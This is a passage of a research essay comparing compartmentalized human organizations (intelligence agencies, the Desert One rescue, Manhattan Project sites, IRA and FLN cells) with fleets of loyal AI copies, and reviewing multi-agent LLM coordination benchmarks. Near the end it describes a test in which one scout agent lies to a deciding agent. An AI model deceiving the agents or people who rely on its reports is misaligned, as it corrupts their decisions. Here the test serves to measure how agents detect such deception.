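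The need for a fact can also change suddenly. A warning analyst whom the CIA quotes thought that missing some compartmented material did little harm on an ordinary day, but that an analyst's need to know might be as great as a policymaker's when an enemy was preparing a surprise. Before North Korea seized the US intelligence ship Pueblo in 1968, most analysts did not know the ship was off North Korea, so they were unlikely to see why odd North Korean naval movements mattered. A list of who needs what, written in quiet times, is likely to be wrong when an enemy is preparing a surprise.

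The CIA study goes further and suggests that the abuse of compartments may have contributed to every intelligence failure since Pearl Harbor. This is hard to test because investigators study disasters, and after a disaster they can nearly always find somebody who had a useful fact. They do not study the cases where withholding the same kind of fact did no harm.

An internal CIA review found that, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts had several times believed that multiple sources confirmed a claim about Iraqi weapons when all the reports came from one person. The agency had concealed the identities of its sources, so the analysts lacked the information they needed to weigh the reports. Jami Miscik, the agency's head of analysis, described the findings to its analysts in February 2004.

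If a claim has an even chance of being true, and three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time support it, it becomes 93% likely. If the three sources are the same person repeating the same story, it is only 70% likely. A fleet of loyal copies that didn't know the sources were the same person would also arrive at 93%, even with perfect arithmetic.

The agency could have reduced the danger without naming anybody by giving each source a random label and using it in every report, so that analysts could count the sources. Even this small change would carry some risk, because an adversary who captured the reports could also group them by label and might work out who had been in a position to know everything reported under one label.

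Legal barriers also prevent information sharing, and loyalty does not remove them. Before 2001, a set of restrictions known as "the wall" separated intelligence work from criminal investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts tried to share information across it, but officials determined to maintain the wall stopped them. Loyal AI copies under the same orders would presumably have maintained it too.

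AI copies might even have maintained compartmentalization more strictly. The 1977 study describes ambitious analysts who took exclusion from a compartment as a challenge and used personal contacts to find out what was in it. This was a security problem, as the study says, but it also moved facts to people who could use them. Copies that followed every rule would leak less, but they would have no informal way to get information that a rule wrongly withheld. Some human motives reduce the harm from missing information, so removing those motives could make that harm worse.

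### The Iran rescue mission

On April 24, 1980, eight US helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz on a mission to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. They had to fly nearly 600 nautical miles by night to a refueling site called Desert One, and at least six had to be fit to continue from there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), prepared by a review group under Admiral James Holloway, explains why only five were.

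About two hours into the flight, one crew landed and abandoned their helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure. The others then ran into clouds of suspended dust and lost sight of one another. Helicopter 5, whose instruments were failing, turned back when it was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One. The pilot later said he would probably have continued if he had known the weather at the site was clear. The crew of the lead transport plane had that information, but nobody passed it on because of the mission's restrictive radio rules. Six helicopters reached Desert One, one of them with a hydraulic failure that the crew could not repair there, and the commanders called off the mission. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport plane, and eight men died.

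The task force knew about the dust. A table in its weather plan showed how often dust clouds occurred in each area and month. But the planners had kept the weather team and the pilots apart to protect secrecy, and an intelligence officer carried the forecasts between them. The pilots said nobody had told them about the dust. The review group did not think direct contact would necessarily have changed the outcome, but it believed the pilots would have been better prepared.

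The forecasters wanted the pilots to arrive safely, the transport crew wanted the helicopters to reach them, and nobody in this part of the story was protecting a career. A fleet of loyal AI copies under the same rules would have had the same trouble, because the crew of Helicopter 5 would not have learned about the weather just by being similar to the transport crew.

Separating the forecasters from the pilots was compartmentalization, however, while radio silence was a separate measure to protect against eavesdroppers. Radio silence would have kept Helicopter 5 from learning about the weather ahead even if every pilot had received the whole plan before takeoff. A uniform fleet that cannot transmit would face the same problem.

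Some missing information had little to do with secrecy. The crew that abandoned the first helicopter had received a warning about a rotor blade spar, but did not know that this type of helicopter had flown 38,216 hours without a cracked spar. A leaking valve or seal could trigger the same warning. The review group thought the staff of an established squadron might have looked into this beforehand.

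To protect secrecy, the planners also went without an independent review of the plan and a full rehearsal. At Desert One, some of the helicopter pilots did not recognize the people giving them orders. The operator of an AI fleet could instead rehearse the entire operation in simulation, out of sight of satellites and passersby, and then delete the copies that took part.

Rivalry did play a role elsewhere. In *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, William Odom, an Army officer on the National Security Council staff, gave the White House a blunter assessment than the published report. He agreed that secrecy had worsened most of the other major problems, but he also blamed rivalry between the armed services for the lack of a ready joint command and accused the intelligence agencies of stalling behind "interagency barriers". Loyal copies of one AI would have avoided much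 of this rivalry and stalling.

The secrecy also worked, since the force reached the Iranian desert without losing surprise. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, success depended totally on secrecy. The reviewers said that whether there had been too much of it was perhaps their most difficult judgment. They concluded that slightly more flexibility, particularly inside the task force, could have helped without necessarily giving the plan away, but cautioned that even all of their suggestions together could not have guaranteed success.

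### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told*. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. Groves thought this also improved efficiency by making them "stick to their knitting".

The benefit that Groves claimed depends partly on motives. A curious physicist may neglect a dull problem for a colleague's more interesting one, while a loyal copy presumably would not. But experiments by McEntire and by Xu and colleagues suggest that extra information can distract a model for other reasons, so a fleet might still get some of Groves's benefit.

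The best-known story on the other side comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls that the Army sent young technicians to run calculations on punched-card machines at the Los Alamos laboratory without telling them what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they completed nine in three months.

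That would be a ninefold increase in speed, but other records suggest a smaller one. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), a history of computing at the laboratory, reports that the group finished eight problems by the end of 1944 and 17 in 1945. The machines arrived only in April 1944, so the group finished eight problems, not three, in its first nine months. The first problem did take three months, though, and the time per problem later fell to about three weeks.

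The technicians also began to color-code their cards, which let them run two or three problems through the machines at once. The laboratory replaced a leader who had become more interested in the machines than in the task. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports that by November 1944 the group had special machines that could multiply three numbers together, and some that could divide. The new equipment would have helped whether or not the technicians knew about the bomb. The color-coding is harder to treat as a separate cause, because Feynman credited such inventions to the technicians' new understanding of their work.

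Feynman's explanation motivated the workers, who were excited to learn that they were fighting a war and began working nights without supervision. A loyal AI instance would not need that encouragement. The workers also learned what the numbers meant, which may have helped them find better methods. For example, they noticed that an error on one card affected only neighboring cards in the next cycle, so they could correct a small deck of about ten cards while the full deck of fifty kept running. An instance would need the same understanding to invent such a shortcut, although an operator could explain how an error spreads without mentioning a bomb.

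People can also do routine work quickly without knowing its purpose. A second group at Los Alamos did calculations by hand, with each person repeating one operation and passing the result to the next. Lewis notes that nobody gave this group the explanation the machine operators received. In a race in April 1944, the hand group roughly kept pace with the punched-card machines for two days, until its members tired. When somebody has already divided a job into steps that fit together, the people doing the steps may need very little context.

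Feynman's account of Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated uranium for the bomb, is a clearer case of missing information. The workers did not know what the uranium was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè, who had to argue for permission to visit, saw them moving a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. Army officials knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a deadly reaction.

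The Army's policy was to keep the information at Los Alamos, and nobody involved gained from the danger. The workers could not report a hazard they did not recognize, and the scientists who would have recognized it did not know how the plant stored its material. Loyal copies of an AI would have been in the same danger if the facts had been divided among them in the same way.

An officer wanted Feynman to give the plant safety rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood how the process worked, and a colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. Once the plant's engineers had the explanation, they set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. Knowing the reasons let them deal with rooms that nobody had built yet, whereas a list of rules would have covered only the rooms Feynman had inspected.

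Los Alamos shows the danger of telling people more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there and a friend of Feynman's, was passing the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union.

### What wider sharing cost

After 2001 the US government set out to share more information. New laws removed most of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigation, and Congress created a Director of National Intelligence whose duties included making information available across agencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials credited wider sharing with helping to prevent several serious attacks and with contributing to the operation against Osama bin Laden in May 2011. But reviews of the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas, and the attempted bombing of an airliner that Christmas still found serious obstacles to sharing.

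Wider access also let one person take a large amount of information. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of State Department cables that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied. The Congressional Research Service connects the leak directly to the cables' wide availability. It notes that support for sharing stayed strong in Congress and the executive branch, and it does not conclude that sharing was a mistake. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, spoke of looking for the "sweet spot" between sharing and security.

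Manning decided to release the cables, which a loyal copy would not do. But an adversary who captured a copy with the same access could take as much, so a fleet of loyal copies would still have to worry about theft. One remedy that agencies adopted was to record who has opened each report, which may deter a person who fears prosecution. Such a record would not deter a captor, but the operator could use it to work out which plans to change.

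After the Second World War, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ relied more on trust. According to the blogger siginthistorian (2022), it had far fewer internal compartments than its predecessor at Bletchley Park. It vetted its staff and then removed artificial barriers to sharing among them, though it kept extra protection for particularly sensitive material and did not let people read another office's reports on demand. This suggests that some wartime compartments had substituted for knowing whom to trust. An operator who has tested one copy of a model knows a lot about the loyalty of the other copies, and could also drop compartments of that kind. The operator would still need compartments that guard against capture.

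That second danger is growing for human agencies. Byman argues that the risk of American secrets reaching an adversary is much greater now than when terrorism was the priority, because China and Russia are aggressively trying to penetrate US and allied services, which jihadist groups had little ability to do. Countries that share intelligence in a group often limit it to what they would trust the least secure member with. A fleet that sent the same information to every instance would similarly have to consider what it could trust the instance most exposed to an adversary with.

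Byman still recommends sharing more with important allies, while accepting that some security violations are likely. US agencies quickly expanded sharing after September 11 and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This suggests that ordinary habits and priorities are part of the barrier, although the benefits of sharing had also risen sharply both times.

### Separating the two kinds of cost

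The historical cases cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the same organizations had both divided information and officials with competing interests. An experiment could vary the two separately. Some teams would receive all the facts, and others would receive them in pieces under a need-to-know rule. Within each condition, members of half the teams would be rewarded only for the team's result, and members of the other half for their own standing. The tasks and the limits on messages would stay the same.

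As an invented example, suppose that teams with shared rewards scored 90 when every member had all the facts and 75 when the facts were divided among them, while teams of rivals scored 80 and 50. Dividing the facts would then lower the cooperative teams' score by 15 points and the rivals' by 30. Missing information would account for 15 of the points the rivals lost, and rivalry would account for the other 15. A fleet of loyal copies could expect to lose only the 15 points due to missing information.

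The experimenters would also have to check that the cooperative teams cooperated. People may compete for credit even when it earns them nothing, and language models may have learned to do the same. The experimenters could count how many of the facts that the rule allows members to share reach the teammates who could use them. If a team passes on nearly all of these facts and still does badly, rivalry is an unlikely explanation.

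Agencies could run a version of this on themselves. One office could stop punishing good-faith mistakes in sharing without changing its access rules, while a similar office widened access and kept its penalties the same. Managers could then plant harmless test facts in the files and count how many reached the analysts whose work depended on them. This test would detect cases where an analyst needed a fact but never knew to request it, which the 1977 survey could not do.

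## What covert cells gained and lost by keeping members ignorant

An underground organization expects the enemy to catch and question some of its members, so it resembles a fleet that may lose instances to capture. Many have split into cells to limit what any one prisoner could reveal, whereas agencies that follow need-to-know rules mostly worry about people who leak. Records of underground organizations are uneven because secret groups keep few files and survivors often had reasons to slant their accounts.

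### How cells work

The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, had a typical cell structure. Its cells usually had four members, called volunteers, and a commander (Horgan and Taylor, 1997, *The provisional Irish republican army*). Each brigade had three or four cells. In theory, a volunteer knew only the commander's identity, and the commander knew only one person higher up, a brigade officer.

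A brigade with three five-person cells has sixteen people, counting the brigade officer. A volunteer who breaks under questioning can name one person, the cell's commander. A commander can name five, and the brigade officer can name the three commanders and whoever gives the brigade its orders. The police try to follow these links from one arrest to the next, so the organization has to cut them first. When a volunteer disappears, the commander moves house, the cell abandons its meeting places, and other members stay away.

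If the police catch the brigade officer, all three cells lose their only link to the rest of the organization. They still have their people and weapons but receive no orders. The organization can prepare for this by giving each commander a second way to make contact, such as a café to visit and a phrase to say there. But a captured commander can reveal both, and the police can then send an impostor.

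Groups that need to work together may use a *cut-out*, an intermediary who carries messages between them without knowing what the groups are doing, or a *letter box*, a person or place that holds messages for someone else to collect. Cut-outs cannot reveal plans they never learned, but they may know where to find the people who send and receive the messages. If several groups share a cut-out, that person's capture can endanger all of them.

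These precautions make communication slow. In the brigade of three cells, a question from a volunteer in one cell to a volunteer in another must go up through a commander to the brigade officer and down through a second commander, which takes four handovers. If each handover takes half a day, the question and its answer take two days each. The sociologist Nick Crossley adds that information can get distorted as it passes through many people, and that each exchange gives an opponent another chance to notice or intercept it.

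### Prosper, 1943

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents into occupied France to organize and arm resistance groups. In October 1942, Francis Suttill, codenamed Prosper, parachuted in to build a network around Paris. By June 1943 it had hundreds of members and covered twelve French departments, according to SOE Agent Profiles' *Francis Suttill*.

The groups in Suttill's network were poorly separated. Suttill and other agents passed messages through the same person in Paris, Germaine Tambour, whom the Germans arrested in the spring of 1943. On June 21, they arrested another member, Pierre Culioli, as he drove two newly arrived agents to a train. He was carrying the address of Gilbert Norman, Suttill's radio operator. The Germans caught Norman and the courier Andrée Borrel late on June 23, and Suttill the next morning. Over the summer they arrested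 hundreds of members and relatives and recovered tons of weapons. WW2 Today's *'Secret War'* puts the number of SOE agents lost at twelve.

The Germans had a second source in Henri Déricourt, who organized SOE's secret flights and let them copy agents' uncoded reports and personal mail before the papers went to London. Because so many agents sent their mail through him, he could expose people he had never met. Borrel told the Germans nothing, but Norman began to cooperate, apparently because they already knew so much that he thought resistance was hopeless.

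Coldspur's *The 'Prosper' Disaster* describes a sharp split between writers who blame poor security and bad luck and those who stress betrayal. Francis J. Suttill, the leader's son, rejects the theory that the British sacrificed the network as part of a deception plan. Stricter cells would have made Culioli's arrest less damaging, but would have given little protection against Déricourt as long as everyone's mail went through him.

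The Germans also forced Norman to send a message to London on his radio. He left out a security check to signal that he was under duress, but London told him not to forget it next time. At the end of July the Germans used Norman's radio to arrange a meeting, and they caught Jack Agazarian, another of the network's radio operators, when he went to it.

An operator could program a fleet to cut off any instance that omits its security check. However, a captor who can read an instance's memory might find both the check and the rule that omitting it is a warning.

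### The FLN in Algiers, 1957

The National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting for Algeria's independence from France, separated its members much more strictly. *Gathering of Human Intelligence in Counter-Insurgency Warfare* (Pierre, 2009), a study by a French officer, estimates that the group had 1,200 fighters and 4,500 political activists in Algiers. The FLN divided the city into 34 districts and kept its military and political branches apart in each.

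The basic military cell had three men, who had no contact with neighboring cells and communicated with their chief only through letter boxes. The bombing network had separate cells for making the casings, handling the explosives, delivering the bombs and placing them. These cells could still coordinate, and early in 1957 they bombed three cafés at the same time. A timetable set in advance would have been enough for that.

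In January 1957 the French authorities gave General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in Algiers. The soldiers labeled every block and group of houses and issued identity cards that tied each resident to an address, so they knew who lived where without having to learn it from prisoners. They also arrested large numbers of suspects and tortured many of them.

Between January 20 and March 31 they killed 200 insurgents and arrested 1,827 people. Pierre estimates that the FLN lost 20% of its forces. If everyone killed or arrested had belonged to the FLN, it would have lost 36% of its 5,700 members, so his estimate implies that many did not belong to it.

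By early April the bomb network no longer existed, and most of the paratroopers left the city. On June 3 three bombs hidden in lampposts killed three people and wounded 88, and more attacks followed. The cells had not protected the network from mass arrests, but the FLN had kept enough people and skills to start again about two months later. The cell structure may have helped with that, though the departure of most of the troops must have too.

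The cells did not protect prisoners from torture, because those who knew nothing could not prove it. Pierre writes that most detainees did not know what attacks were coming, and that most victims of torture gave false information to make it stop. In his view, torture also drove moderate Muslims toward the FLN, and winning the battle by such methods hastened France's loss of Algeria.

In the second phase, under Colonel Yves Godard, the French relied more on infiltration. Captain Paul-Alain Léger recruited agents, mostly relatives of people the FLN had killed or tortured, to report on movements in the Casbah, the city's old Muslim quarter. After arresting most of the FLN's leaders in Algiers, he pretended their headquarters was still working and asked units in the mountains for reinforcements. The French captured the fighters as they arrived and used what they learned to trace other networks.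 Compartmentalization probably made this deception easier, because a unit that knows its headquarters only through messages cannot easily tell who is writing them.

When the pretense became hard to maintain, the French publicly admitted the infiltration, which made FLN members suspect one another. The French captured Saadi Yacef, who ran the FLN's armed operations in the city, on September 24. They killed his lieutenant Ali la Pointe on October 8, which ended the battle.

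### The Provisional IRA's move to cells

The Provisional IRA started out with brigades, battalions and companies, like a regular army. By the early 1970s it had more than 1,000 members in Belfast alone (Field, *The Hollow Hierarchy*, 2017). Horgan and Taylor report that one volunteer under interrogation might implicate up to twelve others, and in one case 35. The Irish magazine Magill reports that in 1976 and 1977 the courts convicted over 2,500 people, mostly Provisionals, of murder, attempted murder, and arms and explosives offenses. One of the group's leaders admitted that they "were almost defeated."

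In December 1977 Irish police arrested Seamus Twomey, a senior IRA figure, and found a document now known as the Staff Report. According to the text, which Alpha History reproduces, three- and seven-day detentions "are breaking" volunteers. The Staff Report recommends putting recruits and men unknown to the police into cells of four, mainly in towns. The idea may have been older, since Magill's *The Bryson Incident and the Provisional IRA* describes a 1973 plan to replace Belfast's companies with 32 cells.

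PRONI's *Trends in Paramilitary Activities*, an official assessment from February 1979, found that the IRA had improved its security and coordination, but only after considerable delay and several setbacks. It predicted fewer but more carefully planned attacks than in the early and mid-1970s. Irish police later said that they knew the key figures but could not identify everyone, because members of one cell did not know who belonged to the others. Their account is an impression and does not measure how far arrests spread.

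The level of violence is a poor measure of what the cells achieved. The Irish Times' *Security files point to emergence of 'dirty war'* gives 297 deaths from the conflict in 1976, 116 in 1977 and 81 in 1978. The largest fall came while the reorganization was just beginning, and the figures include killings by other groups. According to the 1979 assessment, the IRA's loyalist opponents had also become much less active.

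The IRA never fully adopted the cell system. Crossley notes that early attempts to form cells often failed because members of different cells already knew one another. The Staff Report wanted volunteers to operate away from home, but former leaders recalled that they stayed in their own areas, where they knew the escape routes and the people who would shelter them. Field finds that the cells existed mostly in Belfast. Many rural units kept their old structure, and some refused to work with anyone they did not know personally. That made these units hard to infiltrate, although a member who did talk could presumably name everyone.

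The organization also became much smaller, with about 30 leaders and 200 to 350 active volunteers in the 1980s. Stricter selection and the loss of unsuitable members explain some of the decline, so the cells were only part of a wider choice of security over size.

### Why leaders accept exposure

Cells also make it harder for leaders to control their own members. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) that leaders need to direct violence toward political ends, while members may want more violence, prefer other targets or misuse money. To correct them, leaders need orders, reports and accounts, which the police may find, so more control means accepting some exposure. *How Members of Covert Networks Conceal the Identities of Their Leaders* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2021) models a similar choice between hiding and influence mathematically.

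The IRA's leaders tried to gain control over its units by controlling their weapons. They moved many weapons from volunteers to brigade quartermasters, and a unit that wanted to attack had to request equipment and explain what it was for. Senior members could then refuse, but more people knew about each plan. An IRA intelligence manual that Horgan and Taylor quote called for a full file on every member, including occupation and useful contacts. These files would help leaders find the right person for a job, but if the police had found them, dividing members into cells would have protected very little. The police were able to obtain the Staff Report, a plan for greater secrecy, because it had been written down.

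Even with these measures, the leadership's control stayed weak. Local units carried out the Harrods, Enniskillen and Shankill Road bombings without prior approval from either the IRA's ruling Army Council or its Northern Command. In the early 1980s the Belfast Brigade attacked targets partly to embarrass leaders whose electoral strategy it opposed. In June 1996 IRA members shot dead an Irish detective during an attempted robbery. Army Council members denied responsibility, but it later emerged that an officer at IRA headquarters had approved the robbery.

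Field shows that local units were already acting on their own in the early 1970s, before the leaders reorganized them into cells. The leaders hoped the change would strengthen their authority, but it did so only in part.

### Whether real networks follow the predicted shape

The usual prediction is that danger makes members cut their contacts and avoid conspicuous central figures, and that this slows their work. Oliver (2014), in *Covert networks*, reviews the research and finds little agreement, even about what counts as a sparse network. Five of the reviewed studies show how much the samples and results vary.

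| Study | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Erickson (1981) | Secret societies, including the Auschwitz underground and marijuana users in the English town of Cheltenham | Central control of recruitment produced centralized networks, and decentralized control produced decentralized ones |
| Baker and Faulkner (1993) | Three business conspiracies | The networks were centralized, with 23% to 36% of possible links present |
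| Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007) | One terrorist network and one drug-trafficking network | The drug network was more centralized and had a distinct core |
| Helfstein and Wright (2011) | Six terrorist attack networks | The networks became denser over time |
| Crossley and colleagues (2012) | British suffragettes | The network became sparser and less centralized as militancy grew |

Erickson and Morselli's group both describe a tradeoff between security and efficiency. In Erickson's account, people in danger rely on those they already trust, even when a stranger might suit the job better. Morselli, Giguère and Petit argue that traffickers accept more exposure because they have to complete deals regularly, while terrorists can wait a long time for one attack. Their comparison uses only one network of each kind, so other differences between the two could explain the result.

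The suffragettes changed in the direction the theory predicts. But the researchers inferred links from shared arrests and imprisonment, so a change in whom the police arrested could explain part of the shift. Helfstein and Wright found the opposite trend in the attack networks they studied, whose members increasingly formed groups of three who all knew one another. Networks with better-educated members tended to be less dense, perhaps because skilled people needed less help or understood the risk better.

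Density is also hard to compare between groups of different sizes. If everyone has three contacts, a group of ten has 33% of its possible links and a group of a hundred has 3%, although each member takes the same risk. A dense network also isn't always less secure. Crossley points out that people with many shared contacts can watch one another and enforce the rules, which makes betrayal less likely but more damaging when it happens.

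Studies that follow one network over time avoid some of these problems. *Come at the king, you best not miss* examines a drug network whose remaining members police monitored for another year after arresting a key member. Those members put security ahead of efficiency but continued to work together. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, found that heavy police pressure made a network less centralized. They suggest that this flexibility, usually seen as a sign of resilience, may have contributed to the network's downfall.

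The best arrangement also seems to depend on how much pressure the opponent applies. Manzi and Calderoni simulated drug-trafficking organizations in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* and found that efficient ones did better under light enforcement, while secure ones gained an advantage as arrests increased. A fleet's operator may not know how much pressure it faces until instances start to disappear, and by then jamming may prevent it from rearranging them.

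### Distrust, slow links and missing knowledge

Copies with the same goals would avoid some of these problems. Belfast commanders disagreed with their leaders about politics, and rural units guarded their independence. Loyal copies would have no reason to do either, so Shapiro's argument applies less strongly to a fleet, but headquarters would still need reports to learn what had happened.

Some smaller problems would also disappear with AI instances. The IRA manual warned that informants might stop supplying information if they saw no result from it, and told officers to confirm that they had passed it on. An AI instance would not take offense, but it might still need a reply to know that its message had arrived.

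Cells should also be easier to build from copies of an AI than from people. The IRA had to separate people who had grown up together, while an operator can start instances that have never exchanged a message.

Slow links would do a fleet little harm while its network worked. But under jamming, a drone that loses its only contact is as cut off as an IRA cell whose brigade officer is in prison.

Some distrust would also remain among copies after a capture. Once the French admitted that they had infiltrated the FLN, its members likewise had good reason to doubt one another, however loyal each of them was.

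Human prisoners could also protect their organizations by staying silent, but AI instances may not be able to. Borrel revealed nothing, and Agazarian refused to talk even under torture. An enemy that captured a drone could read its memory directly, unless the memory was encrypted or automatically wiped in time.

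## How identical AI agents perform when each knows only part

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly tested groups of AI agents by giving them a shared task and telling each agent only some of the facts. In most of these tests, all the agents run on the same model and have the same goal, so rivalry explains little of what goes wrong. The tests usually measure a *coordination cost*, which is how much worse the group performs than a single agent with all the information.

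### Facts that nobody volunteers

In a *hidden profile* task, the facts that every group member holds favor the wrong answer, while facts that only one member holds point to the right one. Psychologists devised these tasks in the 1980s to study human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts them into HiddenBench, a 65-task test for AI agents.

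In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels stocked with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. North Hill is still the right choice, because a driveway also leads there and the routes to the other two places are about to fail. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Each of these four facts seems minor until it is combined with the other fact about the same route.

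Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups that had to pool the facts through discussion did so 30.1% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 98% alone and 67% in groups. People also did worse when they had to pool facts. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 39% after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had every fact. GPT-4.1 scored lower than the humans in groups (23%) but higher with all the facts (73%).

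The models could use the facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on a set of 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without that rule, weaker groups tended to agree early on the option that the shared facts favored, and the discussion ended before the unshared facts came out. Longer discussions did not solve this, and larger groups did worse. GPT-4.1 groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven only 2%, although the larger groups worked on different tasks.

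A lighter procedure worked nearly as well as making every agent disclose everything, which would turn a divided fleet into a uniform one. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1 from 4% to 80% and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17% to 73%.

The agents in HiddenBench did not know that their information differed. An operator could tell a fleet's instances that their information differs, but this may not help much. On the three tasks that the human groups also tried, GPT-4.1 agents' accuracy rose only from 23% to 37% when they were told about the difference, and to 47% when they were asked to share everything.

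Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. Groups of four Claude instances chose between two options, such as two investments or two properties, in 400 episodes per model. With most models, a majority of the group chose the right option in only 17% to 36% of episodes, but groups of Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts scored near 100%.

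Orders can create a hidden profile without anyone intending it. In the radar raid, for example, only drone 12 has seen the truck towing a radar away. If several drones could discuss what to do, their shared plan would be a reason to go ahead, and drone 12 would have to recognize that its sighting mattered more than the plan.

### Facts that arrive but do not add up

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups that had to combine much more information than in HiddenBench, where a group needed only about a dozen sentences. In its 30 computing tasks, the data was split equally among 2 to 100 copies of one model, and every copy had to give the correct answer for the whole dataset. The easiest tasks needed one result from each copy, such as the largest number in its slice. Harder tasks, such as computing a running total, needed exchanges between neighboring copies, and the hardest,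 such as sorting a list, could need data from every copy.

The table shows how much performance GPT-OSS-120B agents lost by having to coordinate, as a share of what a single agent with all the data achieved. GPT-OSS-120B is one of three open-weight models in the study.

| Copies | One result from each | Exchanges between neighbors | Data from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
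| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The figures for large groups are harder to interpret because the amount of data grew with the number of copies, and the single agent also struggled with more data. On the easiest tasks, the single agent's success rate fell from 97% with two slices of data to 33% with fifty. The 46% loss for fifty copies is therefore the drop from the single agent's 33% to the copies' 18%. The results for two copies are clearer evidence that dividing the data hurt performance, since the single agent still solved 80% to 97% of those tasks.

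The copies organized themselves sensibly. In the search for the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to one copy without being told to. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs to find out why the copies still failed. Some runs had more than one problem.

In 37% of the runs, a copy answered before it had heard from enough of the others. One copy in a group of a hundred contacted only 28 others and answered 208, when the correct answer was 114. In 30%, the copies could not agree. One group of a hundred gave 12 different answers, although 86 of its members gave the same one. In 29%, according to the logs, a copy received all the data and then miscalculated, in one case answering 619 instead of 620.

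The copies could not reliably tell when they had enough information, had no procedure for settling disagreements, and made mistakes in long calculations. Only the calculation mistakes show copies failing when they had all the facts, and the single agent presumably made such mistakes too. On the hardest tasks, choosing one copy to collect all the information worsened results because it could not handle that much data.

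Need-to-know restrictions would make it even harder for an agent to tell when it has enough information. The copies in Silo-Bench knew how many others there were, so they could at least have counted the replies. A drone that does not know how many others are watching the coast cannot tell whether the three sightings it has received are all of them or only a tenth.

In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), the difficulty was combining several good messages. Three "directors" each saw one side of a target structure made of colored blocks. A "builder", who could not see the target, followed their instructions, placing or removing one block per turn. The study tested fifteen models as the directors and always used GPT-4o-mini as the builder.

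An AI grader rated the proprietary models above the open-weight ones for their reasoning about the blocks and the messages they sent. But the proprietary models made less progress toward the target, averaging 39% compared with 53%. Directors that made the best use of what only they could see often asked the builder to remove blocks. Three directors might each ask it to remove a different one, and the builder used up its turns on corrections.

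A message that is useful by itself may therefore be unhelpful alongside the others. This is weaker evidence about fleets of strong models, because the builder was a small, older model. A stronger model might have worked out which of three conflicting requests to follow.

### Separate workspaces and unseen partners

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. Each agent saw only its own instructions and worked in its own copy of the code, but the two could send each other messages at any time. A pair succeeded if the combined code passed the tests for both features.

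In January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that did both jobs. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Letting agents message each other made no significant difference to their success rate, even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages prevented conflicting edits, particularly if an agent sent a plan at the start. But agents that had agreed on who would edit which lines sometimes failed to discuss what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never mentioned the values their parts had to share.

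Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if it hadn't been told. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. So two copies of one model often failed to predict each other even after one had explained what it was doing, which is a problem for the view that copies can coordinate by predicting how the others will reason.

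The researchers suspect, but did not test, that training is partly to blame because it teaches models to distrust claims they cannot check. An agent in a separate workspace cannot check what its partner has done. This may be a difficult problem for a fleet whose instances could be captured, because its agents need some distrust of each other.

Anthropic tested how well models detect a false source. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

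The agent could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted a true one. Need-to-know rules remove this overlap. If only drone 37 knows about the defenses at its station, no other drone can contradict what a captor says in its name. An operator who wants a fleet to notice an impostor has to give some facts to more than one instance, and capturing any of those instances would then reveal them.

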